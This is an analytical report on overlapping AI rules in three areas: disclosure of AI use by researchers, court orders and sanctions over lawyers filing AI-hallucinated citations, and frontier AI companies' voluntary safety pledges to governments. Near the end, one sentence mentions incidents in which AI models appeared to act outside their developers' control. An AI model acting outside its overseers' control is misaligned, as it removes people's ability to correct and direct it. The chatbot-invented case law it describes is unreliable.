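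Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Participants also wanted more disclosure when the AI had done most of the work with little supervision. The sample was small and self-selected, but the ratings are a useful contrast with what authors declare.

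Mohapatra and Pruthi extracted AI-use statements from papers at two conferences. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, 64 per cent of 19,525 submissions disclosed AI use. At the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), 40 per cent of 3,216 accepted papers did. Most statements concerned editing, which participants thought authors rarely needed to declare. At ICLR, 96.5 per cent of statements mentioned editing and only 2.1 per cent mentioned synthetic data. Editing is probably a much more common use of AI, so this difference does not prove that authors hid other uses.

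One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, authors disclosed using AI to polish language, denied that it had any role in the ideas or methods, and accepted responsibility for the content. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the papers had no authors in common. A detector classified the statement itself as AI-generated. Some of the 95 statements may be accurate, but a reader learns almost nothing from them about any particular paper. They would all count as compliance in a survey of disclosure rates.

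| Study | Venue and period | How authors disclosed | Share that disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Leading journals, 2023 to early 2025 | In the published paper | 0.1% |
| Perlis and colleagues | JAMA Network, September 2023 to May 2025 | Question at submission | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | BMJ Group, April to November 2024 | Compulsory declaration at submission | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | EMNLP, 2025 | Main text or submission checklist | 40% |
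| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR, 2026 | Separate section, which organisers encouraged | 64% |

Authors disclosed AI use more often where the venue gave them a set place to do so. The venues also differ in subject and date, and some figures count submissions while others count published papers, so the table cannot isolate the effect of asking for disclosure.

### Why authors stay silent

Of the possible explanations for incomplete disclosure, confusion is the most relevant to overlapping codes. In the Oxford University Press survey, 74 per cent of researchers were unsure what AI use they should disclose. Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) also reports that nearly half of journal authors do not fully disclose their use. Researchers could be unsure because journals contradict one another, or because individual rules are unclear, as the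 ACM's text is on details.

Confusion also cannot explain all of the failures to disclose. The JAMA Network's question covered both creating and editing text, so an author whose article was largely AI-written had little reason to doubt that it applied. Yet few of the flagged articles carried a disclosure.

Many authors also fear that disclosure will count against them. In the same survey, 44 per cent worried about how others would see their work. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated work to a language model less favourably than one who delegated it to a doctoral student. They trusted the researcher less and expected poorer results. The participants were members of the public, so editors may react differently. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment in which disclosure instead settled readers' suspicions and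 increased their trust.

The wording of the conference statements fits the stigma explanation. Almost half of the ICLR disclosures list what the authors did not use AI for, a detail survey participants considered least necessary. These authors seem to be defending themselves against an accusation they expect. High disclosure in a field where AI is familiar also fits the stigma explanation, although ICLR's separate section may explain some of it.

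Finally, authors may stay silent because nobody checks. Avi Staiman, who trains researchers and owns an author-services company, lists this as one of six reasons in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog. The main one, he writes, is fear of the consequences, and he reports growing demand from clients who want traces of AI removed from their texts. His business gives him unusual access to authors and an interest in how publishers treat them. Alex Glynn, a data scientist whom Bradford interviewed, calls undisclosed AI use "a lie" and compares it to an undisclosed conflict of interest.

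The available studies do not show how much each explanation contributes. A journal could test this by randomly showing authors a precise list of uses to declare, a promise that disclosure would not affect the decision, or a warning that staff would check the text. The version that raised disclosure most would point to the main cause, but none of the studies described here ran such a test. A weaker test is possible at JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, which in October 2026 began asking a dedicated question at submission and publishing the answer. Comparing its papers from before and after the change would show the effect of asking authors about AI use, but not the effect of checking their text.

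### What checking could achieve

No study here compares disclosure at a journal before and after it began to check, so it is unknown whether checking increases disclosure. The nearest evidence comes from the AACR's ten journals, where Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over 46,500 abstracts submitted from 2021 to 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). It flagged only 0.22 per cent of abstracts from before ChatGPT, which suggests very few false alarms, and 23 per cent of those from 2024. The AACR required disclosure, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, according to Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

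The AACR journals also prohibited reviewers from using AI. In the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, the number of reviews that the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34, and then it started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50 per cent, but their counts imply about a quarter. The rule may have made reviewers more careful for a few months, or the fall may have been chance, since the numbers are small. In the same study, editors rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before peer review, which gives authors some reason to be cautious about disclosure. However, those manuscripts may have been worse, and the study does not show that editors reacted to the AI text.

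Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that a detector, however accurate, estimates whether a model wrote the text, while a journal needs to know whether the author broke its rule. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviewers break a rule, and a detector flags 18 of them and 2 per cent of the other 980. About 20 of the 38 flagged reviewers would be innocent. Where authors may use AI for editing, a detector will flag many more people who complied. Diaz-Rodriguez recommends structured disclosure, approved tools that protect the confidentiality of reviews, and a way to contest findings. When a detector flags a paper, a journal could check the author's declaration and ask for an explanation if the two conflict.

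The forestry and clothing schemes had outside inspectors, but journals are in some ways better placed to enforce their rules, since an editor can refuse or retract a paper without help from the law. According to Staiman, some publishers have suggested treating failure to disclose AI use as research misconduct. No statute appears to have adopted these rules, so they have not yet served as a baseline.

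### A single standard in draft

The bodies behind many of the rules are now trying to replace the differing requirements with one standard. COPE, the publishers' association STM, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy support the project. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft proposal for a consultation that ran from July to October 2026. Authors would disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Spelling, grammar and formatting would generally be exempt. A list of 18 tasks, from developing hypotheses to translation, would give authors a common vocabulary for disclosures.

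Weaver and colleagues also note in the draft that when a paper has no statement on AI use, its authors may have used no AI, used it too lightly to matter, chosen not to disclose it, or never considered the question. They ask whether journals should require a declaration in every paper, even when authors have nothing to report, as many do for conflicts of interest. That would make a false statement easier to distinguish from an oversight, but it would add work for everyone and might increase stigma by singling out AI.

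Agreement on the threshold for disclosure will be hard to reach. Jones (2026), in *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*, covered a session at the World Conference on Research Integrity where participants voted by standing under signs. Dozens strongly disagreed that researchers should disclose AI-generated ideas they had not used, and a few strongly agreed. Glynn wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can define it, and Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges mathematics journals to require detailed statements. Under the draft guidelines, authors would decide whether a use was substantive by asking whether a colleague in their field would reasonably need to know about it. Authors would still have to interpret that test for themselves, even if journals in every field adopted it.

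## Bar and court guidance on lawyers' use of AI

Journals seldom punish authors who hide their use of AI, but judges can fine or suspend a lawyer whose brief cites a court decision that does not exist. Chatbots sometimes invent decisions or attribute false quotations to real ones, errors that lawyers call hallucinations. Courts often describe these errors in public decisions, which researchers can collect and count.

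### Old duties and new guidance

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal trial court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by serious reasons for changing it. Appeals courts have similar rules. State codes of professional conduct add duties of competence, diligence and honesty towards the court. These duties are binding and predate generative AI.

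In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI tools. Regulators in several states, including California, Florida and New York, had already published their own guidance. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the ABA opinion highlights many of the same ethical rules as the state guidance.

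Individual judges also issued standing orders on AI, which apply to everyone who files documents in their cases. Four judges had restricted AI in this way by August 2023, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). In February 2024, Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 orders, from about 2 per cent of federal trial judges. A later tracker, Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, also covers state courts and lists 145 entries that require disclosure or verification and five that prohibit AI.

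The ABA opinion and most bar guidance are soft law because they advise lawyers on how existing duties apply to AI. A standing order is closer to hard law, since the judge who wrote it can punish a lawyer who ignores it.

### What a lawyer must tell the court

Judge Wendy Berger's standing order in the Middle District of Florida, *In re Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, requires a certificate at the end of every filing. The filer must certify either that nobody used generative AI, or that a human reviewed any text the AI drafted and that every cited authority is real and accurately described.

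The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) contrasts two other judges. Stephen Vaden, then at the Court of International Trade, required lawyers to name the tool, show where in the document they had used it, and certify that they had not leaked confidential information through it. Iain Johnston, in northern Illinois, only reminded lawyers of their existing duties.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has no rule on how lawyers produce their briefs. The court explained in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) that lawyers who sign a brief attest that they have reviewed it and take responsibility for its accuracy.

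| Court or judge | Disclose AI use? | Certify anything? | Who must check the brief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Vaden | Yes, with the tool and the passages | That no confidential information leaked | The signer, under general rules |
| Judge Berger | In effect, through the certificate | That nobody used AI, or that someone checked its output | The filer or another person |
| Judge Johnston | No | Nothing extra | The signer, under general rules |
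| Ninth Circuit | No, unless an error comes to light | Nothing beyond the signature | The signer, who must read every cited authority |

These courts all expect accurate briefs but differ on how to ensure accuracy. Judge Berger's certificate allows a junior colleague to do the review, whereas the Ninth Circuit expects the signing lawyer to have read the authorities personally. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, the amount of checking required under the ABA opinion depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who only briefly checked a trusted research tool's output might therefore follow the ABA's advice and still break the Ninth Circuit's rule.

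Lawyers' duties on AI use can change when a case is appealed. The federal trial court in Dallas has a local rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, according to Frank Unstructured's *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025). The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, has no such rule. In Los Angeles, Judge Blumenfeld requires a certificate that the Ninth Circuit does not, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026).

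A lawyer who checked everything, disclosed every use and signed every certificate would satisfy nearly all of these rules, apart from the few that ban AI. The main burden is finding out what each judge wants and keeping the necessary records. A lawyer would struggle, for example, to tell Judge Vaden which passages came from a chatbot after three colleagues had rewritten them. Many orders also conflate AI with generative AI, according to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). A lawyer who read such an order literally might disclose the use of a spelling checker.

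Forum shopping is unlikely here because federal courts usually assign judges at random, and a line about AI matters far less to a client than other reasons for preferring one court to another.

### Sanctions since *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research. Damien Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of court decisions, that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

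Two appeals courts dealt with similar conduct in 2026, and in both cases concealment made the penalty worse. In *LNU v. Blanche*, an immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs, and the two lawyers responsible did not normally check the citations. One brief cited two cases that did not exist, which the lawyers called typographical errors. At the hearing, one of them denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible.

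The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must attach a sworn statement about AI use to each filing. The judges wrote that an early admission might have brought lighter sanctions.

Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, describes a reply brief to the Fifth Circuit with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer who wrote it first blamed the errors on publicly available versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. She had to pay $2,500.

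Other judges have removed lawyers from their cases. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited invented cases. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years.

Vaquill AI analysed Charlotin's data in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, since many decisions end in a warning. When a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though some amounts include the other side's legal fees. Bar regulators can also act against a lawyer's licence. According to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, the State Bar of California suspended one lawyer for a year, of which she would serve 30 days, and brought charges against two others.

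Law firms' own policies have sometimes failed too. The firm in *LNU v. Blanche* told the court that it had banned AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted that he had not verified the citations in a brief he revised with AI. His corrected version removed the quotation marks from the fabricated quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Court decisions do not record the errors that firm policies prevent, so these cases cannot show how often the policies work.

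### Why the count rose and then fell

Charlotin's database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the quarterly number has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

Neither the rise nor the fall shows whether lawyers follow the guidance. The number of recorded cases depends on how many briefs are filed, how many of them are drafted with AI, how many of those contain invented material, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Suppose people file 100,000 briefs a year and draft 10 per cent of them with AI. If one in 100 of the AI-drafted briefs contains an invented case and courts catch a fifth of these, the database gains 20 cases a year. If people later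 draft half of all briefs with AI, one in 200 of those contains an invented case, and courts catch 60 per cent, the database would gain 150 cases a year, even though people using AI had become half as likely to file an invented case. The number of briefs containing invented cases would still have risen from 100 to 250 a year.

AI use in legal work has grown. Vaquill AI reports that 30 per cent of lawyers in the ABA's 2024 survey used it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used it at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. The two surveys covered different groups, so comparing them does not give a growth rate.

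Detection has probably improved as well. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers replied to the brief without pointing out the invented cases. Anyone can now check citations with free tools, and Charlotin has built a checker. He started the database only in April 2025, so part of the early growth reflects his search for cases.

Charlotin attributes most of the recent fall to better AI models and tools, though part of it may reflect a delay in recording decisions. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, yet only 117 decisions date from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. Errors may also be getting harder to notice. The Ninth Circuit warned that misdescriptions of real cases may do more harm than invented cases, because readers have to study the cited decision to spot them. In 2024 tests, two research tools made for lawyers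 gave hallucinated answers, mostly of this subtler kind, to 17 and 33 per cent of questions.

Most of the entries do not involve lawyers. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill AI's count. In Britain, 64 of the 100 entries in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) involve people representing themselves and 18 involve lawyers, though the collection includes suspected and disputed cases. Bar guidance does not address people without lawyers, who may never have heard of it, so their errors are not evidence of whether it works.

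### What a special rule adds

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt a rule that would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that they had not used generative AI, or that a human had checked its output. Bloomberg Law notes that the rule would have been the first special AI rule at a US appeals court. People argued in many of the 13 public comments that existing rules already required accuracy. In the *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the judges warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

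Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, said in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* that the decision was wise because courts already had plenty of sanctions. An article in the Texas Lawbook added that a certificate could cause satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. A similar dispute arose in Dallas in 2025, when Amazon asked the court in *Allen v. Amazon* to strike a motion because the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had not disclosed his use of AI. The court had to rule on the point and declined to sanction him.

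Less than two years after rejecting the rule, the same appeals court wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem of invented citations was "getting worse—not better". The certificate might not have helped, though. The judges concluded that the lawyer in *Fletcher* had taken no steps to verify her brief, and someone who signs a brief without checking it may sign a certificate just as carelessly.

The better argument for certificates comes from *LNU v. Blanche*. The lawyer who signed the brief said he had not known his staff used AI. To complete a certificate honestly, he would have had to ask them. The Ninth Circuit required sworn statements only from the firm that had broken the rules, which spares careful lawyers the paperwork but does nothing to prevent a first offence.

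The random assignment of judges would allow a good test of what an additional rule achieves when a sanction already exists. In a court where only some judges require certificates, both groups of judges should see similar lawyers, so researchers could run the same citation checker over all the briefs and compare the error rates. They could not rely on the errors that judges find, because judges who write AI orders may also look harder for them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

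Bar guidance can also help courts interpret binding rules. The Ninth Circuit quoted the California bar's advice that lawyers must do more than remove false results when it interpreted the duty of competence, and the citation shows that a voluntary text helped define a legal duty. Guidance also covers conduct that judges rarely see. Under the ABA opinion, lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, and they may not charge clients for learning to use a tool that the lawyers will use regularly. A court that finds an invented case will not usually learn of either breach, so Charlotin's database cannot measure compliance with this part of the guidance.

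### From guidance to general rules

Some states are replacing individual judges' orders with general rules. In Florida, the trial courts for Miami-Dade and Broward counties began requiring lawyers to certify whether they had used AI in any way to prepare their pleadings, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a 2026 change to a state's court rules, apparently also Florida's, that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer could comply with that rule without mentioning AI.

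Legislators have also proposed statutes. Legal 500's *AI Governance In (and Beyond) Privacy* reports that the California Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would require lawyers to verify AI output and keep confidential information out of public AI tools. A New York bill that would require a certificate of human review with any court filing produced with generative AI had stalled by the spring. California's bar had already advised lawyers to verify AI output, so its guidance may have served as a baseline for the California bill. But courts had long required the same thing, and the similarity alone doesn't show which source the legislators used.

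## Pledges by frontier AI companies to governments, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies have made most of their safety promises to governments that attached no penalty to breaking them. Since July 2023 they have made promises to two American administrations and a British regulator, and at a summit in Seoul. Many of these promises cover the same conduct. Researchers have closely examined only the earliest ones.

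### Seven texts

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish each model's capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

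Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope changed between the two rounds. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The July wording therefore would not commit a company to testing a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, but the September wording would if the model was more powerful than the company's previous best.

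The G7 governments published a code of conduct in October 2023, with 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, including a promise to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of those frameworks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

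In October 2026, between the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles, companies also made promises to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten of them had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. The ICO's demands, which largely restate existing law, are that a company have a lawful basis for training on personal data, tell people what it does with the data, let them exercise their rights, and show that its safeguards reduce risk.

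| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test and secure models, share information on risks, label AI-made content | Publish facts about each model, but no report on the pledge | None |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | No formal signing | 11 commitments, including risk management and security | Voluntary OECD questionnaire since 2025 | None |
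| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Assess and limit severe risks | Publish a safety framework | None |
| US early-access framework, August 2026 | Not public | Let the government examine powerful models before release | Not public | No licensing requirement |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Controls on models, an internal team, an outside auditor, board oversight | To a committee of the company's board | None stated |
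| Promises to the ICO, October 2026 | 10 | Clearer information, easier use of data rights, tougher assessment of safeguards | The ICO monitors progress | The ICO threatens to intervene |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 5 | Ten principles, including human control and honesty | None announced | None announced |

### The same companies, the same demands

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all five pledges that have a public list of companies. The table below shows the eight companies that appear in at least three of them. News reports name only some of the companies behind the Dumfries principles, so the last column may be incomplete.

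| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul, first 16 | White House 2026 | ICO 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
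| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Microsoft backed the Dumfries principles but not the accord, which includes outside audits. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed the accord's text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. In May 2026 Microsoft had agreed to let a US government centre test its models before release, as CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI* reports. Government testing is a more intrusive check than an audit by a firm the company picks and pays, so Microsoft was not simply forum shopping for the easiest text.

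Some demands recur in nearly every pledge. Companies promised to assess the risks of their models in the 2023 commitments, the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and, in a narrower form, the 2026 accord. All the public texts except the accord include some form of openness. The 2023 commitments and the G7 code also cover protection of model weights.

One action can therefore satisfy several pledges. Anthropic has a web page that lists its promises and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend it to other companies in an earlier version of their paper. The page shows, for example, that the White House, G7 and Seoul texts all require internal and external risk assessment. A single round of tests on a new model counts towards all three, so overlapping pledges create less work for the company than it sounds. The overlap also makes the effect of any one pledge hard to isolate,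 because the company might have run the same tests for the other two, or without any pledge.

### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. The commitment to red-team models, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models itself, whether outsiders test them, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it satisfied the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

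Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but companies satisfied roughly half of the indicators, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. They had to decide, for instance, what counts as "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

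OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper, published in October 2025, reports an average of 54 per cent in its abstract and 53.3 per cent in its results.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored nothing, and none got all three points. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each and two other companies got one each, so the total is 8 out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent. The second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

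The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and so satisfied the commitment by default. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. On protecting model weights, by contrast, a company that mostly builds on other developers' models got zero for not describing how it protected its own. Part of the gap between the averages for labelling and weights therefore comes from how the researchers scored commitments that did not apply. Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should write different commitments for different kinds of company.

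### Disclosure, compliance and effect

The study gives a company a point if the researchers found a relevant document and a zero if they did not. The scores therefore measure disclosure, which is at best a rough guide to compliance. If two companies guard their model weights equally well, but one does not describe its safeguards online for fear of helping thieves, only the other scores. A third company could describe safeguards that its staff ignore and score just as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything.

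An earlier check suggests that a company can earn a point with weak compliance. A year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's programme for rewarding reports of flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points on this commitment, including one for covering its AI systems. OpenAI may have widened the programme in the meantime, or the two checks may have applied different standards. Stein-Perlman said that even a programme with many exclusions arguably complied, because the wording was so loose. He thought that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, often weakly.

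The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Their search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began months before the signing could earn a point. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. In the terms used for the chemical industry's code, the study estimates C(1), conduct under a code, but not C(0), conduct without one.

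Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the rest. These are nearly the same comparison, because the July group consists of the forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, no better than Adobe or Palantir, which signed later. Size and experience with frontier models explain the gap at least as well as the date of signing does. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the business practices of the early signatories better.

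A better test would compare signatories of the White House pledge with similar developers that had not signed it. Mistral and xAI were the obvious candidates in 2024, but both made the Seoul commitments that May, seven months before the scoring ended. Using them would mean comparing developers that made both pledges with developers that made only the Seoul one. That would come close to measuring the effect of an additional code, but two companies are too few to average out other differences between developers.

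### Pledges with and without reports

The G7 code is the only one of the seven texts with a standard form for reporting on the pledge itself. The OECD introduced the form in February 2025. Organisations describe how they identify and test for risks, protect their systems, handle incidents, label AI-made content and invest in safety research, and the OECD publishes their answers online. About 20 organisations filed in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as large Japanese companies and some much smaller firms. Filing is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the reports.

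These reports make companies easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions, whereas Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of scattered documents to compare companies on the 2023 commitments. But companies never formally signed the G7 code, so there is no list of who should report, and a developer that files nothing has broken no promise. The 2023 commitments name 16 companies but provide no reporting form. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, for example with a report from every signatory six months after signing.

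Companies can also misjudge their own compliance. In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing facts about its models. The researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards reports of security flaws, but did not state that the programme covered its AI systems. A standard report would let readers compare such claims, but somebody would still have to check them.

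No study has compared companies' conduct under pledges that require reports with their conduct under pledges that do not. The sixth commitment offers a small hint, because it is the only one in the 2023 text that a company breaks simply by not publishing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and all except Apple reported inappropriate uses. But even OpenAI missed two of the seven reporting indicators, on its model's limitations and its appropriate uses. The duty to publish did not ensure that companies published everything required, but it did let outsiders see what was missing.

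The ICO has the strongest position of any body that has received these promises, because it is monitoring the ten companies' progress and the duties behind the promises are already law. It has also opened formal investigations into X and xAI, which are not among the ten, over personal data and the Grok chatbot. The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, so the companies' promises could in time serve as a baseline, though they would be hard to separate from the law they restate.

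### Early access to new models

Some companies have also pledged to give the government access to their models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements cover tests before and after a model's release.

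An executive order in June 2026 called for a broader "voluntary framework". Developers may give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, according to Clark's *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (2026). The government decides which models qualify through a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains. The order requires no licence or approval. It also includes instructions to help hospitals, banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including the most powerful models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

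The pressure behind the framework began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The models returned on 1 July. Within weeks of offering companies a voluntary scheme, the administration had shown that it could stop the sale of a model by other means. Companies could still decline to take part, but they had a strong reason to join. Clark reports that some AI leaders feared the voluntary reviews would turn into stricter controls on releases.

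Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes a 4 August meeting between officials and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, held after several incidents in which AI models appeared to act outside their developers' control. Outsiders do not know which companies have accepted the framework or what they accepted. If it works, government experts may learn far more about new models than they could from public reports, but researchers applying Wang and colleagues' method to it would have nothing to score.

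### Sharper pledges or replacements

Governments may be learning from loose wording and making each pledge firmer than the last, or they may be holding new signing ceremonies instead of checking whether companies kept their old promises.

The history of outside audits supports the favourable reading. When the first companies signed in 2023, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology. Under the 2026 accord, every signatory must work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls work as intended. The accord set no timetable, but on 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed one (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the earlier White House promises had comparable dates.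 By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

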